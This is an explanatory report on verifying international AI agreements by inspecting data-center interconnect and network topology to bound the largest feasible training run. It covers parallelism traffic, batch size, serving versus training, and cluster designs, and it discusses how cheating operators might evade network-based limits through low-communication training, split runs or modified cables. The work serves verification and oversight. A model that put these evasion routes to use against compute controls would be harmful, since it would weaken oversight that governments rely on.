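# Interconnect and network topology as evidence of a data center's capacity for frontier-scale training

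## What can a data center's network show about the training it could host?

Interconnect is the equipment, such as cables, switches and network cards, that carries data between the chips in a computing cluster. Network topology is the pattern in which that equipment joins the chips. Both interest people who study arms control for AI because training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time) requires thousands of chips to work on a single job for weeks or months, exchanging results throughout. A hall full of chips with poor links between them is therefore much worse for training a very large model than a hall with the same chips and good links. An inspector who can examine the links can estimate the largest training job the hall could run.

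This section assumes an agreement, so far hypothetical, in which states or companies promise not to train models above some size without permission. Each party hands over a list of its data centers, their contents and their purposes. A site on the list is a declared site; the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported. The operator runs the site, and the verifier checks the operator's claims. An inspection is a visit by the verifier's staff under rules that both sides accepted beforehand. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to a precedent in nuclear arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, for narrow tasks such as confirming the number of reentry vehicles on a missile.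 Counting the ports on a switch is a similarly narrow task. Finding undeclared data centers is a separate problem that inspecting network equipment cannot solve.

Parties would want to establish an upper limit on the largest job a site could run so that they can check on one another while protecting their secrets. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to restrain their own AI programs if they cannot check that rivals are doing the same. Inspecting what the chips are computing could expose the model, the code and the training data, which operators guard closely. Asking only for a limit on what the site could do is a more modest request. Scher and Thiergart (2024) include this step in the procedure they propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier would locate the AI chips, set aside the facilities that cannot support a large training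 run, then check that the capable ones are not doing one. Safely setting aside more sites would reduce disputes over access to code.

"Large" here usually refers to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that go into training. FLOP is often confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform per second. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk" and use it partly because the science of AI safety does not yet offer a better measure to write into a treaty.

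### Capacity, use and history

A data center's switches and cables are evidence about whether it could run a training job of a given size. That is easily confused with whether it is running such a job or has already run one. An agreement would normally forbid actually running the job.

To learn what a site is doing now, a verifier needs evidence of the computation itself, such as logs kept by the chips or readings from sensors on their power supply. Network traffic can also help. One of the six layers of verification in Baker and colleagues' scheme is a network tap, a device vetted by both sides that copies the data passing between chips for confidential analysis. Tracing the cables between cabinets shows an inspector only what the chips could exchange, not what they are exchanging. In a talk on *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne, of the Institute for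 AI Policy and Strategy, says he wants operators to be able to prove claims about both a data center's configuration and its operation. He notes that some network chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and up to date.

A data center's past network is even harder to verify than its present one, because cables can be moved and an inspection is evidence only of how the chips were connected at the time. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, so that an inspector can later reconstruct which training runs took place. Shavit also raises the idea of exempting chips from this logging if their connections rule out large-scale training, but leaves aside how a verifier could confirm afterward how those chips had been connected.

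Still, the three claims constrain one another in one direction. A site that cannot run a job is not running it. If the verifier also knows, from seals, cameras or repeated visits, that the wiring has stayed the same since January, then the site has not run the job since January either. Finding that a site is capable supports no comparable conclusion, so network evidence is useful mainly for showing that a particular site could not do the job. Shavit stresses that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware, and compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, bomb material. A powerful network, like a centrifuge, does not by itself show misuse.

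Any claim about what training a data center could host holds only for a particular date and network configuration. A site that can't train a frontier model with its current cabling might be able to after a week's work installing new switches. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that operators could easily reconfigure groups of chips deliberately cut off from fast outside links, so a verifier would have to monitor them comprehensively.

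### One rack and one hall

A rack is a steel cabinet, somewhat taller than a person, that holds servers stacked like drawers. Each server, or node, typically contains four or eight accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

Every link between accelerators has a bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second, and a latency, which is how long even a tiny message takes to arrive. The speed of large transfers depends mostly on bandwidth, while latency limits a stream of tiny messages when each has to arrive before the next calculation can begin.

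The fastest links join a limited group of accelerators called a scale-up domain. In older designs the group is one node, and in newer ones it is often the whole rack. Shavit gives a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second for NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 data-center chip, and 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card of the same generation. He calls this gap the main difference between data-center and gaming chips.

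Bundles of cable run from the racks to banks of switches. The cables and switches make up the back-end fabric, the network that connects the scale-up domains to one another for training traffic. Links between accelerators within a data center often exceed 400 gigabits per second, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later version of Scher and Thiergart's report. 400 gigabits per second is 50 gigabytes per second, roughly an order of magnitude below the H100's links inside its own small group.

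The hall also has a slower front-end network, which carries user requests, management commands and data being loaded. An inspector should still count it, because nothing physical prevents an operator from sending training traffic over it.

### From equipment to ceiling

The argument from the network to the largest possible job has four steps:

1. Frontier training needs many accelerators on one job.
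2. Those accelerators must exchange data fast.
3. Fast exchange needs equipment that an inspector can see.
4. So the equipment bounds the job.

Training a frontier model within a year takes thousands of chips. Shavit assumes an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second at full speed and projects that a well-proportioned model with a trillion parameters would need 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. One chip would need about 4,000 years for that, so training the model within a year would take about 4,000 chips, and more in practice, because chips never reach full speed in a real training run. The argument that training requires thousands of chips holds only near the frontier. Ten H100s could in principle supply the computation for GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, in a year. Baker and colleagues also focus on the frontier, defining large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips over several months.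 They estimate that frontier development in early 2025 used nearly hundreds of thousands.

The chips that train a large model must exchange data fast. The model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so developers split it across many, and each chip needs results from the others. Copies of the model trained on different data also have to combine their updates. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes a single training step as computation interleaved with collective communication among the chips, and a run consists of thousands or even millions of steps.

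Slow links can make a training run impractical even when the chips are the same. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that each step requires one terabyte to cross a link and that the run has 100,000 steps. At 400 gigabits per second, each transfer takes 20 seconds and all of them together take 23 days. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good household connection, each transfer takes over two hours and all of them together take 25 years. These figures shouldn't be used for an actual site, because real clusters spread the load over many links and compute while they send.

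Network equipment is visible partly because so much money is spent on it. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* attributes roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models to the network fabric, at facilities that can cost more than a billion dollars. That money buys switches, optical modules and thick bundles of fiber, which are hard to pass off as something else. A determined cheater might still tamper with individual parts. The 2025 version of Scher and Thiergart's report, which addresses cheating by states, calls for random physical inspections, cameras to catch changes to the wiring, and monitoring of the cable supply chain in case someone has modified an approved slow cable to make it faster.

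A slow network makes a training run take longer rather than preventing it, so the network limits how large a run a site could finish in a given time, such as six months. This limit is only an upper bound, because a site with an excellent network may have too little power or too few chips to use it. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) calls bisection bandwidth, the lowest total bandwidth between any two halves of a network, the "dominant determinant" of how well training scales across a cluster. That is too strong as a general rule, since what a job needs from the network depends on how developers arrange the job, but it gives an idea of how important engineers think the network is.

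### Who relies on the argument

Researchers noted that large-scale training uses high-bandwidth networks before they treated a data center's network as evidence of what it could train. Shavit wrote in 2023 that developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of specialized accelerators with high bandwidth between them, and contrasted these with consumer chips. But in calculating how many chips to inspect, Shavit ignored network limits and assumed, to be safe, that operators can split training perfectly across any number of chips. Wasil and colleagues went a little further in 2024, listing a data center that exceeds a "networking limit" set by an agreement as one example of an unauthorized data center. Their list of things for inspectors to check on site, which they present as incomplete, includes chip identifiers, activity logs and total computing power, but not switches or cables.

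Scher and Thiergart's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that an operator could assert that it is not doing a large training run because the physical connections between its chips would make one highly inefficient. The verifier could check this without seeing algorithms, weights or data. The report proposes creating this limitation on purpose by capping the bandwidth between small groups of chips.

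The two big verification reports of 2025 put much less weight on interconnect. Baker and colleagues count a set of chips as a large-scale cluster even if it is scattered over many locations, as long as one entity controls it. They chose this definition partly to cover chips that serve users from many places, but it also means that a cluster can count as large without good links. Harack and colleagues go further and assume that developers can train large models across many separate data centers with minimal loss of efficiency. If that were false, they say in a footnote, a state that paid extra for one enormous data center would reveal that it was probably building an immense model. Since they assume it is true, they expect no such unambiguous signal from hardware.

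Harack and colleagues say they assume this for planning purposes. They want verification schemes that still work if the assumption is true, and such schemes will also work if it isn't. They cite evidence for the assumption, including Google's training of a Gemini model across several data centers. The Gemini case is weak evidence that slow links are enough, because a job can span several buildings and still depend on very fast links between them.

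### The main objection

The weak point of the argument is the claim that the chips must exchange data fast. Developers with fast networks have little reason to limit traffic, so they may communicate far more than training requires. If the chips in the invented run above worked separately for 400 steps between one-terabyte exchanges, the household connection would finish all the transfers in 23 days, the same time the fast link took with an exchange at every step. Researchers call such methods low-communication training, and they have to find out by experiment whether the resulting model is as good and how much extra computation the methods need.

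Shavit already cited work suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips with slow links might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive, and suggested that governments could respond by regulating the high-capacity switches needed to network such chips quickly. Scher and Thiergart seem right that a ban would change the incentives. With no limits on training, developers will put large runs in a few big, efficient data centers. Under a ban, a cheat would accept a good deal of inefficiency to stay hidden, and might spread the run over several groups of, for instance, 5,000 chips each. The verifier therefore has to calculate the ceiling from the least traffic a competent cheat would need, allowing for the expense and inefficiency the cheat would accept, rather than from the traffic that developers normally generate.

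## Which kinds of training need heavy traffic between chips, and why?

The minimum traffic a competent cheater would need depends on what accelerators send one another in ordinary training and how much of that they could do without. Pretraining requires the most traffic. It is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text.

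Pretraining repeats a single step many times. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model's layers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and finally into a prediction. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors to the gradient, which contains one number per parameter and gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the predictions. An optimizer, usually a variant of Adam, then adjusts the parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 235,000 steps of 63 million tokens each.

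Each training step needs the parameters produced by the previous one, so steps must run in sequence, and developers can divide only the work within a step among chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists four basic ways to do this: by batch, within a layer, by layer and by expert. Large runs combine several of them.

### Splitting the text

In data parallelism, each replica of the model computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas have to average these gradients before the optimizer step, or their weights would diverge. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums the gradients and sends the result to every replica.

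Suppose n replicas form a ring and each cuts its gradient into n equal blocks. In every round, each replica passes one block to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers for that block and passes the sum on in the next round. After n − 1 rounds each replica holds the finished sum for one block. The finished blocks then travel round the ring, which takes another n − 1 rounds. Each round brings a replica 1/n of a gradient, so if the gradient has size G, each replica receives

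2(n − 1)/n × G

and sends the same amount. That comes to G for two replicas, 1.5G for four and almost exactly 2G for a thousand.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove that rearranging the messages cannot improve on this. For each number being summed, at least n − 1 messages must pass before any participant can hold the full total, and the other n − 1 participants must then each receive at least one more. That makes at least 2(n − 1) messages shared among n participants. They mention that the switches can do the adding instead. This roughly halves what the accelerators must exchange, so an inspector who finds such switches should allow for them.

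Plain data parallelism uses a lot of memory. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter when training with Adam: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer's records. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need 16,000 gigabytes on every accelerator. In sharded data parallelism, each accelerator stores only a slice and fetches the rest when a calculation needs it. Sharding the gradients and the optimizer's records adds no traffic, because the exchange still consists of the same two phases. If the parameters are sharded too, each accelerator must collect them from the others once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, which raises total traffic by half. With all three sharded across 1,024 accelerators, the trillion-parameter model takes up only 15.6 gigabytes on each.

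Operators can avoid some of that extra traffic. *ZeRO++* (2023) cut traffic between nodes to a quarter by compressing the numbers sent and by not collecting the parameters across nodes a second time. A verifier who used the standard volume for fully sharded training would overestimate the traffic a careful operator needs.

### Splitting the model

Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications of a single layer among several accelerators. Each computes part of the result, and they must combine the parts before the calculation can continue. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) arranges the multiplications so that a layer needs only two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. *ZeRO* counts six in total when developers discard activations to save memory and recompute them later.

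The four or six operations per layer move more data as the amount of text grows. If a layer whose activations are lists of 12,288 numbers is divided among eight accelerators, each accelerator receives about 129,000 numbers per token from six all-reduces. A layer of that width has roughly 1.8 billion parameters, so each accelerator holds about 226 million of them and receives about 450 million numbers when the replicas exchange gradients. Tensor traffic exceeds gradient traffic after about 3,500 tokens, and a replica in a large run processes far more than that in one step.

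Developers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain. On the 2019 equipment that *ZeRO* describes, bandwidth fell from 300 gigabytes per second to 12.5 when traffic left the node, which reduced efficiency. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the traffic for GPT-style models with up to a trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism accounted for over 75% of the data. For the largest model, about 300 gigabytes moved between accelerators inside a scale-up domain, compared with about 6 gigabytes between accelerators in different domains. More than 99% of accelerator pairs exchanged no data.

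Pipeline parallelism divides a model into stages of consecutive layers and assigns each stage to a group of accelerators. Activations pass from one stage to the next, and their gradients pass back. The traffic is light, but stages spend time waiting for work. To reduce the waiting, developers split the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share for a simple schedule with s stages as (s − 1)/(s − 1 + m). With 16 stages and an undivided batch, each stage is idle 94% of the time. With 64 microbatches that drops to 19%, and better schedules can nearly eliminate the waiting. Traffic also shrinks relative to arithmetic as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the activations but quadruples the arithmetic.

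Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative blocks, called experts, in a layer and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different accelerators, so each token's activations have to travel to the chosen experts and the results have to come back. Any accelerator may need to exchange data with any other that holds an expert, so the traffic pattern is much denser than in the models that Wang and colleagues studied first.

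Heavy traffic can cross between nodes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 accelerators with 16 pipeline stages and with experts spread over 64 accelerators in eight nodes. The developers avoided tensor parallelism, which they considered resource-intensive, and overlapped the expert and pipeline traffic with computation to hide the delay. One complete set of experts across all 16 stages took up 1,024 accelerators, half the cluster. If a verifier restricted the links between groups of 64 accelerators, this layout would have to send both pipeline traffic and gradients over the slow links.

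The table gives the traffic volumes for one step. P is the number of parameters, n the number of participants, h the width of a layer, t the number of tokens a replica processes in the step, and k the number of experts that process each token. Volumes are measured in numbers, each of which takes one, two or four bytes.

| Way of splitting | What crosses | How often | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 2P(n − 1)/n received per replica |
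| Fully sharded data | Parameters twice, gradients once | Layer by layer in every step | About 3P per accelerator |
| Tensor | Partial results | Four to six all-reduces per layer | 8ht(n − 1)/n to 12ht(n − 1)/n per accelerator and layer |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | At each boundary between stages | 2ht per boundary |
| Expert | Activations to the experts and back | Twice per layer in each pass | Up to 4kht per layer |

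### Why larger batches do not solve the problem

The volume of gradients does not depend on t, the amount of text each replica processes per step. A developer who is short of bandwidth between replicas can therefore give each replica more text per step and exchange gradients proportionally less often, up to a limit called the critical batch size.

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text. Averaging over more text reduces the noise, so the optimizer can safely take a larger step. But once little noise is left, two batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch mostly repeats work.

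McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let S_min be the smallest number of steps that could reach some level of performance, however large the batch, and E_min the smallest amount of data that could reach it, however many steps that takes. The critical batch size B_crit is E_min divided by S_min. A run with batch size B then needs

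steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of gradient exchanges and twice the minimum amount of data. If DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens were exactly the critical size, a cheat who made it a hundred times larger would need about half as many exchanges but about 50 times as much data, and so about 50 times as much computation. Making the batch even larger could not reduce the number of exchanges much below half.

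McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions." They tested it on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. That accuracy is enough to rule out a hundredfold saving but not a threefold one.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data, and hardly at all with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule in which the critical batch size, in tokens, is 22.91 × D^0.47 for a run on D tokens. By this rule, a run on 100 times as much data can use a batch about 9 times larger, but it still needs about 11 times as many steps. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,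 the rule gives a critical batch size of about 35 million tokens, a little over half the batch size DeepSeek used. The paper applied the rule only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens, about a hundredth of that length, so an error of a factor of two is not surprising. It does suggest that a verifier shouldn't treat the rule as a hard limit.

Developers can train with larger batches, and so with fewer exchanges, by changing the batch size during training or by using a different optimizer. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start of training, climbs quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training brought a one-billion-parameter model to slightly better quality with 43% fewer steps. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with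 the newer Muon optimizer at twice the batch size of the AdamW baseline. These methods roughly halve the number of exchanges. Larger reductions need low-communication methods such as DiLoCo.

### Training compared with serving

Serving a model to users requires only the forward pass, so replicas have no gradients to share with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how large a difference this makes in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, supervised their work.

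Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which has the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek-V3. At two bytes per number, the gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. Each replica sends that much and receives that much in every step, so with steps of about 10 seconds the traffic averages 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11. For serving, they assume a unit of 72 accelerators, each producing 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 million bytes per second, or about 10^6. On these rounded figures, training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between replicas as serving does, and their small prototype showed a similar ratio.

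The estimate is rough but seems sound. By the all-reduce formula, a replica transfers 1.34 terabytes in each direction if there are two replicas and nearly twice that if there are many. The 10-second step is also reasonable. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. If each of the 2,048 accelerators performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 40% of the peak that Shavit assumed for an H100, a batch of 63 million tokens would take 19 seconds. Both corrections are small compared with a factor of 100,000.

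Average traffic over a step can understate how fast the links need to be, because the gradients are ready only toward the end of the step. Suppose there are many replicas, each filling a unit of 72 accelerators, and every accelerator has a 400-gigabit link out of the unit. The exchange then takes about 0.75 seconds. After 10 seconds of computation, that delay is tolerable even if the accelerators sit idle during the exchange. With links a hundredth as fast, the exchange takes 75 seconds, and the accelerators spend most of their time waiting. Epoch AI calculates that on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, exchanging full-precision gradients for a model of this size would take eight days per step and 5,000 years for the whole run.

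The 100,000-fold gap applies only to traffic between replicas. Inside a replica, serving a large model can also require very fast links. Zhao and colleagues calculate how communication limits the speed of DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to nine experts in a layer. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. With 32 tokens in flight per accelerator and a 400-gigabit link, the communication takes 121 microseconds. Their schedule needs two such periods per layer, so the 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With the links inside a GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's 72-accelerator rack, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

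On those figures, a single token generates up to 11.5 megabytes of traffic inside the replica, while its text takes up two bytes outside it. At 10,000 tokens per second, each accelerator would handle about 115 gigabytes per second, more than twice what a 400-gigabit link can carry. Fast links within a rack are therefore weak evidence of training, because an operator who only serves users also has good reason to buy the fastest available. An inspector learns more from the links between racks.

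The boundary also has to enclose everything that serves one request, so an operator that splits serving between groups of accelerators needs those groups on the same side of any slow link. Zhao and colleagues mention that in production DeepSeek processes prompts on one group and writes answers on another. The first group must send the second the keys and values that the model has stored for each prompt, which take about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If a 72-accelerator unit processed prompts at the full rate in the MIRI example and passed on all the keys and values, it would send 5 × 10^10 bytes per second, close to the figure for training. Loading a new model also requires a large transfer, but it happens rarely and the data flows in only one direction.

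### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary serving work. Epoch AI explains that it takes more accelerator time than the updates because memory speed limits it.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the accelerators that write answers do not need the newest version of the model and often use parameters two to five steps out of date. They can keep working while a new version arrives, so a slow link does not hold them up the way a slow gradient exchange holds up pretraining.

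The best-known test is INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with the help of outside contributors. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a central group of training nodes that computed the updates and a changing population of machines around the world that generated the answers. Some of these machines could use consumer graphics cards. Relay servers sent them each new version of the model, and a machine could begin downloading before the relay had the whole file. The relays kept only the last five versions to avoid running out of disk space, and the system usually rejected answers from outdated versions anyway. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as the training nodes.

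This worked because the data was small enough to send over slow links. At two bytes per parameter, the model is a 64-gigabyte file, which takes about nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 20 kilobytes of text. The training nodes still needed good links to one another because they sharded the parameters and gradients, but they made up only a fifth of the compute.

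INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence about the frontier. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, so the heavy traffic of pretraining had already taken place elsewhere. The model was also small. Each new version of a model with 671 billion parameters is a 1.34-terabyte file. A group that fetched one every hour would need about 4 × 10^8 bytes per second, which is several hundred times less than pretraining requires but several hundred times more than serving does. At the 10^6 bytes per second that serving needs, a single version would take more than two weeks to arrive. Prime Intellect ran the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

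Reasoning training may also need fewer updates. McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have larger critical batch sizes, because chance affects the results more, and the Dota 2 agents they studied could use batches of millions of time steps. Those agents were not language models, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning training could need fewer exchanges between chips.

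How much this weakens a limit based on the network depends on how much of their compute developers spend on reinforcement learning. If a developer spent half its compute that way, with INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio, 40% of all its work would run on accelerators that need no fast links between replicas. If it spent a tenth, the share would be 8%. A verifier who counts only well-connected accelerators would miss that work, and an operator could do it at a site that could not have pretrained the model.

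### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. If it changes all the parameters, the chips exchange a gradient as large as in pretraining at every step, but over far fewer steps. A slow network that would make pretraining take decades might delay a few hundred steps of fine-tuning by only days.

Adapters also reduce the size of the exchange. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original parameters and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. A 7,000 by 7,000 matrix has 49 million parameters, while a pair of 7,000 by 16 matrices has 224,000, less than half a percent as many. Replicas need to exchange gradients only for the thin matrices. Adapters save almost no traffic inside a replica, because the activations that cross between accelerators in tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism stay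 the same size.

Combining adapters with reinforcement learning is probably the hardest case for a verifier who relies on the network. The machines that write answers would already hold the frozen model and need only the latest adapter. For the 671-billion-parameter model, an adapter half a percent as large would be 6.7 gigabytes. A link running at 10^6 bytes per second, the rate ordinary serving needs, could carry it in under two hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name reinforcement learning and LoRA as possible exceptions to their argument. They leave open whether reinforcement learning under such a limit could make a model significantly more capable, and whether developers could use LoRA for pretraining.

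## How is the network of a large AI cluster built?

Data leaves an accelerator either over the fast links of its scale-up domain or through a network card connected to the switches of the back-end fabric. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 accelerators in which the links inside each node carry 1.8 terabytes per second per accelerator, counting both directions. OpenAI and Microsoft use network cards of 800 gigabits per second with the GB200, a chip of the same generation, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026). Such a card carries 0.2 terabytes per second, also counting both directions, which is about one-ninth of the bandwidth within the scale-up domain.

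The network cards plug into leaf switches in the same rack or a nearby one. Spine switches connect the leaf switches, and in the largest clusters core switches connect groups of spines. At these speeds copper cable works only up to about 3 meters, so most links between racks use optical fiber. Each end of a fiber needs a transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. The industry analysis *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the reach of the cheaper types at about 50 meters. Modules that reach between 500 meters and 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances ten times as much or more. An operator has little reason to pay for long-range modules on a 20-meter link, so finding many of them suggests that the network extends to another building.

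Many fibers pass through a patch panel, a frame of sockets where technicians can change a connection without pulling new cable. NVIDIA's recent designs also use shuffle boxes, which split the fibers of one bundle among several destinations and contain no electronics. An inspector who follows a cable to a patch panel or shuffle box still has to find out where the connection goes next.

The front-end network has its own switches. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a front-end network that connects accelerators to storage and also carries very large training runs across several sites. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that one major firm was training across several islands over front-end Ethernet because it was cheaper than extending the back-end fabric. So the front-end network can, in practice, increase the size of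 the largest training run a site can support.

### Fat trees

Most large GPU clusters use a fat tree, also known as a Clos network, in which layers of switches connect every accelerator to every other. Araujo and colleagues give the example of a switch that handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second each. A leaf switch uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for spine switches. Thirty-two leaf switches and 32 spine switches form a group of 1,024 accelerators. Core switches with one cable to each group can join 64 groups, or 65,536 accelerators. Below the top layer, every switch has as many cables going up as going down, so total bandwidth does not shrink from one layer to the next.

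In such a network, everything in one half can send to the other half at full speed. With N accelerators, each with a network card of speed b, the bisection bandwidth (the total between two halves, for the worst way of halving) is therefore

(N/2) × b

In the group of 1,024 accelerators, one half can send data to the other half at 512 × 800 gigabits per second, or about 410 terabits per second in each direction. Engineers call this full bisection bandwidth and describe the network as non-blocking.

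Operators can save money by running fewer cables upward. A leaf switch with 48 cables to accelerators and 16 equally fast cables to the spine has an oversubscription of 3:1. If all 48 accelerators send data to other leaf switches at once, each gets a third of its card's speed. With an oversubscription of r between groups, the bandwidth between two halves made up of whole groups is

(N/2) × b / r

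An inspector can calculate r by counting the cables above and below a layer of switches and noting their speeds. Empty upward ports also matter, because the operator could fill them later to lower r.

### Meta's Llama 3 cluster

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the cluster on which Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models. Each rack held 16 H100 accelerators in two nodes, with one leaf switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 accelerators with full bisection bandwidth. A third layer, oversubscribed 7:1 (Meta writes it as 1:7), joined eight pods in the same building, for 24,576 accelerators.

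Network cards ran at 400 gigabits per second, so a single pod had a bisection bandwidth of 614 terabits per second. Eight pods would have had 4,915 terabits per second without oversubscription, but with oversubscription they had about 702, only 14% more than one pod. If every accelerator had tried to send data to another pod at the same time, each would have had 57 gigabits per second.

Meta still trained across the pods, using up to 16,384 accelerators, more than five pods' worth, and arranged the work to suit the network. Tensor parallelism over eight accelerators stayed inside a node. With 16 pipeline stages, a replica took up 128 accelerators, so 24 replicas could fit in a pod. The exchange between replicas was therefore the natural traffic to send over the lower-bandwidth top layer, since accelerators can fetch parameters in advance and so tolerate some delay.

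Utilization was 43% on 8,192 accelerators and 41% on 16,384, a drop Meta attributes to smaller batches per replica. Both configurations were too big for one pod, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much oversubscription slowed training, but it can't have slowed it enough to make the run impractical. A site with 7:1 oversubscription between pods of this size could host a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was a frontier run in 2024, so an inspector who ruled out every site without full bisection bandwidth would have missed this one.

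Meta reduced the ratio to 2.8:1 for later clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*). The same ratio applies between buildings. Latency still rises with distance. It is 7 times higher between racks in the same part of a building than inside a rack, 15 times higher between parts of a building and 30 times higher between buildings.

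Patel and Nishball describe a similar design for roughly 100,000 H100s. It has four islands of 24,576 accelerators, each with three layers of switches and full bandwidth inside. A fourth layer connects the islands with 7:1 oversubscription. At 400 gigabits per second per accelerator, one island has a bisection bandwidth of 4,915 terabits per second. The whole cluster has only about 2,800, because the two halves with the least bandwidth between them are pairs of islands, connected only through the fourth layer. A site's bisection bandwidth can therefore be lower than that of one of its parts, so a verifier needs both figures.

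### Planes

In 2024 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody built full-bandwidth trees for large clusters because a fourth layer of switches and optics would cost too much. Newer designs avoid much of that cost. Araujo and colleagues split each 800-gigabit network card into eight 100-gigabit ports and connect each port to a separate network, called a plane. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits has 512 at 100 gigabits. Within a plane, 512 leaf switches serve 256 accelerators each and 256 spine switches join them, so two layers are enough to connect 131,072 accelerators at full bisection bandwidth. The eight planes would need 6,144 switches, three fifths as many per accelerator as the three-layer tree.

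OpenAI's pretraining jobs show that multi-plane networks work at frontier scale. It has run jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 accelerators over such networks, the smaller one on a GB200 cluster with four planes of 200 gigabits. NVIDIA sells its own version of the design. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes that version for the GB300 generation and names Vera Rubin as the latest generation in the series. It puts total deployment at more than a million accelerators across tens of customers' clusters, though this is the vendor's own count.

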